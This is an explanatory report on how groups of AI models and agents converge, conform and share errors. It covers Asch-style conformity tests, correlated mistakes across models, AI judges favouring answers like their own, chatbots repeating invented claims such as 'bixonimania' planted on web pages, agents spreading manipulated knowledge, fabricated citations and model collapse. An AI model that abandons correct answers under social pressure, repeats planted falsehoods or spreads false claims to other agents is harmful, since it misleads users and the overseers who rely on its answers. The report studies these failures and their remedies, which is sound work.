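Agents then meet in pairs and share their best observations, up to a fixed number. They choose these in proportion to what they believe, so an agent that is 90% sure of B and may send ten observations sends nine for B and one for A. A second setting controls how strongly agents tend to meet others who already agree with them.

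When agents met at random and could exchange a lot, the group converged on the truth. When they could exchange a lot but mostly met like-minded agents, the group split into two confident camps, which was the worst outcome. When agents could exchange only a little, results were middling however they met. The split mainly harmed agents that had started with a misleading observation. Ten observations for B, each 60% reliable, are enough to make an agent 98% sure of B, and agents in the wrong camp could collect that many from one another even if every agent was honest.

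These reasoners are ideal in the narrow sense that they weigh each observation correctly, but they don't account for a like-minded sender having selected it. A reasoner that knew where its evidence came from and how the sender had chosen it could discount a one-sided sample. The effect also weakened when observations were more reliable, and even in the worst setting, sharing left the population slightly better off on average than no sharing.

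The simulation gives only limited support for slowing agents down. Less exchange helped when like-minded agents kept to themselves, but mixing the agents helped more, and once they were mixed, more exchange was better.

### Games without a right answer

Except for the Groningen simulation, none of these experiments has a ground truth, and none looks much like the work that companies give to agents. In an interview for *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026), De Marzo describes the majority experiment as "two arbitrary options, no memory, no stakes, no correct answer". The goal of the naming game is to match the others, so an agent that follows the crowd is playing well. In the majority game, an agent has no other basis for choosing. Neither result shows that an agent would give up a correct answer because others disagreed.

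Researchers have separately tested whether models give in to a majority, using versions of a 1950s experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch. He had people judge the length of lines after hearing others give an obviously wrong answer. Dolan reports that Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia ran such a test on models that were right 100% of the time when alone. Many gave in to a wrong majority, and did so more readily when the others were supposedly scientists or judges than when they were supposedly children or chatbots. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) asked leading models the same question many times, with and without an invented consensus, and found that the consensus shifted the answers.

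In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), however, two Llama models and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B almost never followed a unanimous wrong majority. The Llama models did so in at most 0.9% of trials. When the researchers told the models that this was the Asch experiment, the Llama models did not change their behaviour, but gpt-oss-120B began to conform. It may have been reproducing a famous result from its training data. Some of the conformity in other studies could have the same cause, since the set-up is easy to recognise.

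In the Asch-type tests, some models abandoned a correct answer under pressure from a majority, but how often they did so depended heavily on the model and the wording. A group with a reliable way to check its answers should be much harder to mislead than the majority rule suggests.

But agents doing real work make many decisions without such a check, such as what to name things, which format to use and which approach to try first. ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* gives the example of programming agents that keep using an inefficient function because it is already common in the code. The code runs and passes its tests, so nobody has a reason to reconsider. The games are a fair model of such choices, and agents also form conventions outside the laboratory. Those that shared a message board at OpenAI invented several.

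A more serious gap is that every group of language models in the naming and majority games consisted of copies of a single model. A slight bias shared by all the agents can decide the outcome for a group of a thousand. In a group of different models, the biases might cancel out, unless they all favor the same option.

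## Tests of whether different models make the same mistakes

A group that mixes models from different companies should be harder to mislead than a group of copies, because the other models can outvote a mistake that only one model makes. Developers already rely on this when they let several models vote on an answer or have one model check another's work. It works only to the extent that the models make mistakes independently. Since early 2025, researchers have tested several hundred models and found that their mistakes overlap heavily.

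### What extra opinions are worth

When eleven models answer a yes-or-no question, the majority is wrong only if at least six of them are wrong. If each model is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that exactly *k* are wrong is the number of ways to pick *k* models out of eleven, times 0.2 to the power *k*, times 0.8 to the power 11 − *k*. Adding this up for *k* from six to eleven gives 1.2%, so the majority is right 98.8% of the time.

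Correlation takes most of this gain away. Let ρ be the correlation between two models' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the models always fail on the same questions. If one model's error has variance σ², the average error of *n* models has variance σ²[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] / *n*. The average of *E* independent models would have variance σ² / *E*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

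*E* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Eleven models with ρ = 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.8 independent models (11/6). As *n* grows, *E* approaches 1/ρ, so at this correlation even a very large group is equivalent to no more than two independent models.

The formula alone does not determine how often a majority vote is right, because that also depends on how the correlation arises. In one simple case, the eleven models all give the same answer on half of the questions and judge independently on the rest. Then ρ is 0.5 and the majority is right 89.4% of the time. Voting cuts the error rate from 20% to about 11%, compared with 1% if the models judged every question independently.

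### How often models share a wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two public leaderboards that publish each model's answers to multiple-choice questions. One covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, the other 71 models and 14,042 questions. For every pair of models, they measured how often both picked the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. On the 71-model leaderboard, the two models picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On the 349-model leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

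The team also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, then simulated employers who each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview from any of 20 employers, compared with the 0.3% expected if the employers had ranked them independently. Applying to more employers therefore helped applicants much less than it should have. Some of those who got no interviews were presumably poor matches for the job, so the gap isn't all error.

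In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula for *E* to nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and their majority view counted as correct. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. The nine models voting as a panel were right 72.0% of the time, and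 the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. If models with the same individual weaknesses had voted independently, the panel would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Kohli estimates that ten people's labels on this and two similar tests were equivalent to four to six independent opinions.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including still newer models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. Voting among the models can't solve those problems, because no model gives the right answer. The average correlation between pairs of models would have predicted a rate of only about 2%.

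Correlations between pairs don't determine how often a whole group fails. For example, three models that are each wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two, might all be wrong together on a quarter of the questions or on none. Seventeen problems is a small number, and a few may have faulty official answers. But Chen found the same excess on a harder set of mathematics problems and in programming.

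The form of the question also matters. When 79 graduate-level science questions came with answer options, at least one model got each of them right. When Chen removed the options, every model failed on ten of the 79. With options to choose from, some model in a large pool is likely to guess correctly, so multiple-choice tests probably understate how often models fail together in open-ended work. (Five AI judges graded the open answers, so this figure is less certain than the others.)

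In forecasting, the overlap seems larger still. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people, a figure that comes from earlier research. Some correlation is unavoidable, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction.

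In nearly all these tests, each model answered alone. Agents in a collective also read one another's answers, which should make their errors more similar.

### Whether better models are alike because they are right

Good models can agree because most questions have one right answer. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions. Raw agreement is therefore weak evidence that models make the same mistakes, so Kim and colleagues counted only the questions that both models got wrong.

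Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, instead subtracted the agreement that two independent models of the same accuracy would reach:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they are independent, both are right on 64% of questions and both pick the same wrong option on 1.3%, so their expected agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 75%, κ is 0.28, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that narrowly prefer different options still count as similar.

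When Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with models of similar accuracy from other developers, the similarity of their mistakes (κ) still rose with accuracy. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, even after allowing for company, design and size.

Wrong official answers can make better models look more alike in their mistakes, even if their real mistakes are independent. When the official answer to a question is wrong, every model that gives the true answer is marked as mistaken. Suppose 3% of the official answers are wrong. These questions would make up less than a tenth of the recorded errors for two models that truly fail on 30% of questions, but about half for two models that truly fail on only 3%.

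Faults in benchmarks' official answers are common enough to matter. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flagged questions on which stronger models did worse than weaker ones. Of these, 81% had a wrong or subjective official answer, compared with 3% of the other questions. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), a set of models all gave the same answer, which differed from the official one, on 8.9% of 1,500 questions about images. This agreement doesn't prove the models right, because when two of them both missed the official answer, they picked the same option 64–74% of the time, compared with 26–27% by chance.

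Faulty official answers don't fully explain the shared mistakes, though. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on estimating unknown quantities and found that their errors correlated at about 0.65 by the more cautious measures. An audit flagged 5.5% of the official answers as suspect, but removing those questions changed the models' average error by only about 5%.

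Researchers disagree more about how much question difficulty explains shared mistakes. Some questions are hard for everyone, so models might fail on them together without sharing any particular flaw. When *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) allowed for the difficulty of each question, the measured correlation between models shrank sharply and in some cases became slightly negative. Kohli also allowed for difficulty, but found that it explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters, or 14% when the questions were divided more finely.

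The two results differ partly because the studies measured difficulty differently. Kohli used how much people disagreed about a question, whereas the other study inferred difficulty from the models' own successes and failures. If every model has learned the same falsehood, the question about it will look difficult under the second method, and correcting for difficulty will remove the shared error that a user should worry about. The correction makes sense for finding out whether two models are unusually alike, but it gives little reassurance to someone who relies on a majority vote and doesn't know which questions are hard.

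### Similar answers to open-ended questions

Many of an agent's choices have no right answer, and shared preferences matter for those choices too. The earlier experiments on conventions used copies of one model, so they did not show whether the biases of different models would cancel out.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They measured how similar the answers were by converting them into lists of numbers that represent meaning and comparing the lists. Similarity between different models' answers to the same request averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, while answers to unrelated requests score 0.1 to 0.2. Different models sometimes used identical wording. For example, DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and GPT-4o, from an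 American one, both advertised a phone case "with bold, eye-catching" designs.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to unrelated requests are a poor comparison, since any two answers on the same topic will look alike. They found that two answers to the same request score about 0.7 for similarity even when they express different ideas. A much smaller effect remained, with pairs of answers in the original data scoring above 0.8 about two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. The original study also collected no answers from people, although people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Wenger and Kenett (2025) did compare models with people on other creative tasks and, according to Kim and colleagues, found that models' answers resembled one another much more than people's did.

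The critics don't dispute that some answers dominate. In their own test of 15 newer models, 80.5% of the metaphors about time used a river, although time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. When a group has to settle on one option, the most popular choice matters more than the variety among the rest. If four in five agents start with the same idea, an agent that follows the majority will adopt it, whichever company made its model.

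### Where the overlap comes from

Training on the same text is the most plausible cause of shared mistakes. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that models reproduce factual errors from the text they learn from, although later stages of training remove some, such as popular misconceptions. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four language models answered 3,000 yes-or-no questions about 300 writing systems, and all four were wrong on 172. Training on the same text would explain this, but some of the questions may be hard.

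Such evidence is circumstantial, because the leading companies don't disclose their training data and nobody can retrain their models on something else. *Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining Corpora* (2022) comes closer to a causal test using an earlier generation of models. Models first trained on different data made less similar mistakes than models first trained on the same data.

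Having the same supplier adds surprisingly little to the correlation between models' errors. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested whether 15 openly available models could tell true claims from false ones, using both the models' internal states and their written answers. The table compares the correlation of errors within and across model families (usually one company's models) in this test and two others.

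| Test | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, internal states | 0.36 | 0.26 |

In Kohli's panel, the three most strongly correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and Claude and Gemini were the most correlated pair. On the larger leaderboard that Kim and colleagues used, the rate of identical wrong answers was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and about 8 points higher for models with the same basic design.

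Jiang and colleagues suggest that models may also resemble one another because developers train them on other models' output, but none of these studies measured how much of the overlap this explains. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although the team knew of no public link between them. Independent training is very unlikely to produce that much agreement, so the two models probably have a common origin, whether through copied output or something more direct.

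### AI judges that favour models like themselves

Developers increasingly use one model to judge another's work, where shared mistakes are especially damaging. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge 39 others' written answers to as many as 8,707 questions, without access to the official answers. They used κ to measure how similar each judge was to each model on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of that correlation reflects the models' accuracy, but after the team accounted for accuracy, it still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. For instance, one Qwen judge marked a smaller Qwen model correct on 71% of questions and a Llama model on 67%, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice versions, 51% to 41%.

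A judge can produce this result without favoring related models. Without the official answer, it can only compare an answer with its own, so it accepts the mistakes it would have made. Kim and colleagues found the same effect when they treated one model's answers as the official ones. Every model used this way overrated weaker models and underrated stronger ones, because it marked right answers wrong when they differed from its own.

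Evidence on whether models share preferences, as distinct from mistakes, is mixed. In a medical test, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge model ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked it. Telling the judges which model had written each answer slightly reduced the effect, so they weren't simply favouring a name. But *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no preference for answers from the judge's own model family after adjusting for quality. A judge may prefer its own answers without preferring those of related models, so developers can't assume the bias has a fixed size and have to measure it for each task.

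### Which remedies help

Choosing varied models helps a little if they are about equally accurate. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how differently 38 models write by compressing pairs of their answers together, since texts with common patterns compress better. They then tested groups of five models on ten sets of questions. Groups chosen for variety gave wrong majority answers to 11.4% of questions, compared with 12.7% for random groups of the same accuracy.

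Chen found that voting among three different models of similar quality was about 3 percentage points more accurate than voting among three answers from the best single model. Voting lowered accuracy when the models differed in quality. On harder questions, the vote of three models was on average 10 points less accurate than the best of them alone, because the two weaker models could outvote it.

Picking one model from each company reduced the effective number of opinions in Kohli's panel from 2.2 to 1.9. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges closed almost none of the gap on the main test. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

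Gorbett and colleagues show why variety does so little. Suppose two models wrongly accept a share *p*₁ and *p*₂ of false claims. The share that both accept is:

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.36, both accept the same 9.8% of false claims. Lowering ρ to 0.26, the figure for models from different families, reduces this only to 8.2%. Halving each model's error rate while leaving ρ at 0.36 reduces it to 4.2%. A developer choosing a second checker would therefore usually gain more from a more accurate model than from one in a different family. The measured benefit of mixing families was even smaller than calculated. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one way of reading the internal states and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

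There is less direct evidence for using varied sources. In the 2022 experiment, models trained on different data made different mistakes, but combining them did not significantly improve accuracy. The simulation from Groningen supports mixing agents that hold different evidence, though its agents were idealised reasoners. None of the voting tests above gave different models different documents to work from, which would be the natural next experiment.

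Some tests can detect shared mistakes without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and that it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. In written answers, this test caught between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models had both accepted. It can't catch a false claim if both models accept it and reject its opposite.

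Checking answers against ground truth can raise accuracy much more than voting can. In the test on Colombian law, the majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, but at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4%, so a perfect check could have raised accuracy to that level. On Chen's mathematics problems, the best single model solved 83.6%, while at least one model solved 94.8%. The 98.4% and 94.8% are upper limits, but running a program against tests or checking a proof by computer can come close to such limits for some kinds of work. On each of the remaining 5.2% of Chen's problems, which every model got wrong, a perfect check would reject all 67 answers and mark the problem as unsolved, whereas a vote would return one of the wrong answers.

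## Invented facts that AI systems repeated as true

When a model answers from memory, its mistakes come mostly from its training. Many chatbots also search the web before they answer, so they can repeat a false claim published only the day before, and chatbots from different companies can all find the same page. Two people have tested this by publishing claims they had made up and therefore knew were false. In 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, invented an eye condition called bixonimania. In 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, invented a hot-dog-eating contest.

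### From two blog posts to a medical journal

In an interview with Scientific American (*This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*), Osmanovic Thunström says she invented a condition called bixonimania to show her students where a chatbot's information comes from. The condition supposedly turns the eyelids pink after long exposure to blue light, such as the light from screens. Early in 2024, her team published two posts on the blogging site Medium. The team then posted *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024) on 26 April and *Bixonimania* (2024) on 6 May to Preprints.org, which publishes studies before other scientists have reviewed them.

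The papers contain many clues that they are fake. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser", and his university does not exist. The funders include a Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, and the first paper's acknowledgements include a professor at Starfleet Academy, for the use of her lab on the USS Enterprise. The first paper's results section contains the words "this entire paper is made up". Other clues require some knowledge to spot. Both papers give the wavelength of blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is the range from green to red, and the second reports effects on skin types Q and Z of a scale that runs from I to VI.

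Three chatbots were already describing the invented disease bixonimania as real in April 2024, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which relays a report in *Nature*. Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini said it was caused by too much blue light, and OpenAI's ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some users had asked about bixonimania by name, while others had asked only about discoloured eyelids and blue light. When Osmanovic Thunström described just the symptoms, she first got suggestions such as conjunctivitis and allergies. Bixonimania came up only after she ruled those out and mentioned her screen time.

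The dates suggest that the chatbots found the claim by searching the web. Osmanovic Thunström's explanation emphasizes training data, but training and releasing a model usually takes months, and in April the first blog post had been online for only a few weeks. The first paper was at most a few days old and the second did not exist yet, so the earliest answers must have been based largely on two blog posts.

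In November 2024 the claim reached a peer-reviewed journal, *Cureus*. In *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) examined 250 real patients with periorbital melanosis (POM), or dark circles around the eyes. They found that patients with more severe dark circles spent more time looking at screens. Discussing this finding, they wrote that "Bixonimania is an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure", and cited the second fake paper. The invented condition seemed to fit a real finding, which probably made it easier to accept.

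The corrections took far longer. *Cureus* retracted the article on 30 March 2026, and *Nature* published its report a week later. On 10 April, Preprints.org withdrew both *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* and *Bixonimania* for "fabricated and non-authentic content", almost two years after posting them. Several chatbots then began to give corrected answers. Publishers and chatbot developers could each stop the claim on their own services once they knew about it, but no single organisation could stop it everywhere, and a developer may already have trained a model on the text.

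### Why a search finds the invented page

A search system ranks pages mainly by how well they match the question, and partly by how prominent the site is and how often other pages mention the subject. None of these factors shows whether a page is true. On a common question, such as what Plato thought, thousands of reliable pages compete for the top places. But at first, the only pages that matched the word "bixonimania" were the ones Osmanovic Thunström's team had written.

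Germain needed only one page on his own little-visited website to get AI systems to repeat an invented claim. As he explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the page ranked the best hot-dog eaters among technology journalists, put him first and cited a South Dakota contest that never took place. Within 24 hours, Google's AI answers and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that hardly anyone searches for this subject, so one page could easily dominate it.

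Both tests used subjects with no competing pages, so they don't show how often AI systems would repeat a false claim when answering a common question. The weakness still matters commercially. Germain cites a study in which ChatGPT was asked for the best product of some kind and, in about 44% of cases, drew on a blog post in which a company ranked itself first. He also found AI answers about a medical product that relied on a fake study the company behind it had put online.

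Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, published a rival ranking with herself at the top, but the AI answer still named Germain as champion. He thinks this happened mainly because his own BBC article had repeated the claim to expose it as false, and a few blogs had also picked it up. If he is right, the search system treated a correction as further support for the claim.

### How the warnings get lost

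The warnings in the bixonimania papers were in details that a summary usually leaves out. Neither paper's abstract states that the study is invented. The second paper's methods section describes "Fifty made-up individuals", but its abstract refers to them as "Fifty participants". Search results often display only the abstract, and a person or program that read only the abstracts would have had to notice the wrong wavelengths or the impossible skin types to realize that the studies were invented.

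Banchhor and colleagues mention bixonimania in a single sentence, and only their reference list shows that the sentence relies on a preprint with a suspicious title. It is unclear whether an AI tool suggested the reference or the researchers found it themselves. Either way, a chatbot that later cited their article would be citing a peer-reviewed journal. Osmanovic Thunström believes this made the condition rank higher in chatbots' answers, but she offers no measurements.

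The same thing can happen when people pass text from one chatbot to another. In United Nations University's *The Invisible Handshake* (2026), Tshilidzi Marwala argues that users who ask a second model to improve the first one's answer believe they are getting a second opinion, but the second model tends to build on the text it is given. Each transfer removes context and signs of doubt, which creates what Marwala calls an "illusion of independent validation". He gives no data, and his argument probably overstates how readily models accept errors, since many do point out mistakes in what they read. But even those models can't take account of a warning that the previous summary left out. Marwala suggests tagging AI output so that later systems can recognise it, which would restore part of the record of where the text came from.

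### One source that looks like five

By the end of November 2024, someone looking into bixonimania could find five documents that treated it as real: two blog posts, two preprints and a journal article. Suppose this person starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that an unfamiliar condition exists, which is odds of 1 to 99. Suppose also that a document describing a condition is three times as likely to appear if the condition is real. Bayes' rule then gives:

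odds after reading = (1/99) × 3ᵏ

Here *k* is the number of independent sources. One team wrote four of the five documents, and the fifth took the claim from that team. The 250 patients in the journal article were not evidence for bixonimania, because nobody had diagnosed them with it. So *k* is 1, the odds are 3 to 99, and the probability is about 3%. If all five documents were independent, the odds would be 243 to 99, a probability of 71%.

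If the reader then asks three chatbots and counts each answer as a further source, *k* appears to be eight and the probability rises above 98%. But all three chatbots may have read the same five pages. Using chatbots from different companies would not help, because the common origin is what the chatbots read, not how their developers trained them. The reader can tell that the eight sources are one only from their provenance, and the summaries had removed most of it.

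### False claims that outlast the agent that spread them

Agents can spread a false claim by talking to one another, without any web page. Ju, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities*, set up simulated chat rooms in which agents with different personalities discussed a topic and all agents could read every message. The researchers had altered one agent so that it treated a false claim as true and tended to argue for it with plausible evidence. The other agents were ordinary and had harmless instructions.

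The false claims spread easily to the ordinary agents, and spread further as the conversation went on. Claims designed to stir up conflict spread slightly less easily than plain factual errors. The altered agent did about as well as before on a broad test of knowledge, so an operator who checked only its general ability would have found nothing wrong.

Some of the ordinary agents saved their conversations and searched them later, as many agents now do with their notes. These agents kept repeating the false claims after the altered agent was no longer active. De Marzo and colleagues similarly found that an opinion persisted in a group after they removed the stubborn agents. In this case, the claim also survived in a shared store, so an operator would have to clean the records as well as remove the agent.

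The models in this experiment (Vicuna, Llama 3 and Gemma) are much weaker than today's, so the rates of spread it measured may not apply to current models. But newer models can still be influenced this way. In Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's 2026 test, an invented consensus shifted the answers of leading models, and false beliefs also took hold among the OpenAI agents that shared a message board.

### References to papers that do not exist

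A reference is supposed to show where a claim came from. Language models sometimes produce references to papers that don't exist, usually with a believable title and the names of real researchers. Authors who don't look up these references then publish them, and others may copy them from the published reference list.

Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, summarise the two largest counts of fabricated references. Topaz and others, in *The Lancet*, audited about 2.5 million biomedical papers and found 4,046 fabricated references. The share of papers with at least one rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 458 in 2025 and 1 in 277 in the first weeks of 2026. Zhao and others examined 111 million references in four collections of papers and estimated that about 147,000 of those from 2025 were invented. The rate ranged from 0.21% on bioRxiv, a server for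 biology preprints, to 1.91% on SSRN, which mostly hosts social science.

Both studies show a steep rise in invented references, but their estimates differ widely. Zhao and others estimate that about one in 370 references in biomedical papers from 2025 was invented. The *Lancet* audit confirmed only about one in 24,000 over its whole period. Part of the gap comes from the years covered, but most of it probably comes from the methods. The audit checked only references with an identification number, which many invented ones may lack. It counted a reference as invented only if the number led to a different paper and no database contained the title. Zhao and others counted titles they could not find and subtracted the share that was already missing before language models came into use. Neither study proves that a model invented any particular reference, since fraudulent publishers also fabricate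 them.

Invented references have also appeared in papers at AI researchers' own conferences. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 that the company GPTZero found in 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2025. Three to five expert reviewers had read each paper. In *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at three language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference. According to *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), the number of confirmed invented references at one computing education conference rose from three in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

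### How well AI checks sources

Software can also look up references, and can do so for millions of papers that no person would have time to check. The *Lancet* audit relied on automatic checks, including some by a language model. Badalova and Mayr tested five of the available tools on 104 references that they had verified by hand, 33 of which were invented or had serious errors.

| Tool | Bad references caught (of 33) | Real references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
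|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker, which uses a language model to search the web for doubtful cases, missed only one bad reference but wrongly flagged half of the real ones. These false flags would be a nuisance in a single paper but a much bigger problem across a whole literature. If 0.27% of references are invented, 100,000 references would include 270 invented ones. At the rates in the table, RefChecker would catch about 262 of them but also flag about 50,600 real references, so only about one flag in 200 would be correct. The test covered just three documents, and the tools would probably do better on tidier reference lists, since many of their errors came from misreading PDF layouts or from gaps in the databases.

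Better input can make checks for invented references much more accurate. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of the references in 50 surveys of AI research could not be traced. Repeating the check with the surveys' source files gave a fabrication rate of about 0.14%. Almost all of the 17% came from errors in extracting and classifying the references. People still have to confirm what the tools flag. In *Testing Our Foundations*, manual checks of 464 suspicious references confirmed only 30 as invented.

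Even a perfect tool of this kind would have passed the bixonimania reference in *Cureus*, because the preprint existed and its title, authors and web address all matched. These tools test whether a source exists, not whether it is true or supports the sentence that cites it. An AI system that read the whole preprint would very probably notice that the text describes its participants as "made-up". Current models can easily do this kind of check, and it would catch careless citations as well as hoaxes.

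Someone who wanted to deceive would leave such statements out, and Osmanovic Thunström warns that others may do this. The checker would then have to trace each claim to whoever first observed it and find out whether anyone else had observed it independently. For bixonimania, that search would have led from the journal article to a single preprint by the team that invented the condition, without turning up a real patient.

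## Models trained on the output of other models

Text about bixonimania may end up in the training data of future models, along with much other AI-generated text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) draws on a sample of more than 5 million web pages from 2019 to 2026. The share containing AI-generated text rose from almost nothing before 2022 to nearly 25% by August 2026. It was lower on government and university sites, and highest among the pages least connected to the rest of the web.

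A developer has months to filter out bad text before training on it, while the operator of a trading program has seconds to react. But a filter can remove only what it can detect, and some of the damage comes from text that looks harmless.

### A bell curve that shrinks

Model collapse can occur even in a model as simple as a bell curve. In each generation, 100 numbers are drawn from the current curve. Their mean and their variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, define the curve for the next generation. Each new curve is therefore based only on the latest 100 numbers.

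The variance tends to shrink because the calculation uses distances from the sample's own mean, which always fits the sample at least as well as the true mean does. With *n* numbers in each generation:

expected variance after *t* generations = original variance × [(*n* − 1) / *n*]ᵗ

For 100 numbers, the expected loss is 1% of the variance per generation, which leaves 37% of the original variance after 100 generations. This is an average over many runs, and a few runs that keep much more variance pull it up. In the median run, only about 13% remains.

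Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* when calculating the variance removes this bias but doesn't prevent the collapse. The variance averaged over many runs then stays at its original level, but *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) proves that the variance in each run still shrinks to zero in the long term. After 100 generations, the median run has about 36% of its original variance left. When a sample happens to be narrow, the next curve is narrow too, and the new data contain no record of the earlier width.

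When models train on the output of earlier models, the rarest material disappears first. Suppose that one document in 1,000 mentions a certain fact and that each generation of models writes 1,000 new documents for the next to train on. The chance that none mentions the fact is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or 37%. If that happens, no later generation can recover it. A correct finding that few people have written down is therefore more likely to be lost than a common mistake.

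### Replacing old data or adding to it

The best-known demonstration with language models is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in *Nature* by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024). They fine-tuned (further trained) a small language model from Meta on Wikipedia text, had it write a continuation of every passage, and fine-tuned the next generation on those continuations. By the ninth generation, the model continued a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When a random 10% of the original text was kept in each generation's training data, performance declined only slightly.

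Shumailov and colleagues distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses rare material, from late collapse, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original data. They warn that indiscriminate training on model output causes "irreversible defects". But in their main experiment each generation's data replaced all earlier data, whereas older data on the web remains available for training later models.

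Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared what happens when model output replaces earlier training data and when it is added to that data. They trained small language models on simple children's stories, and each generation wrote as many new stories as the original dataset contained. The error on real test stories rose from one generation to the next when the new stories replaced the earlier ones, but stayed level or fell when the earlier ones were kept. The larger amount of data does not fully explain this difference, because models trained on equally large but entirely synthetic datasets still got worse, though more slowly.

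The result can be worked out exactly for linear regression, which estimates how an output depends on several inputs. Suppose there are *d* inputs, each generation adds *T* data points, and the random noise in the output has variance σ². An earlier analysis by Dohmatob and others covered replacement, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues extended it to accumulation:

error when replacing = [σ²*d* / (*T* − *d* − 1)] × *n*

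error when adding = [σ²*d* / (*T* − *d* − 1)] × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²)

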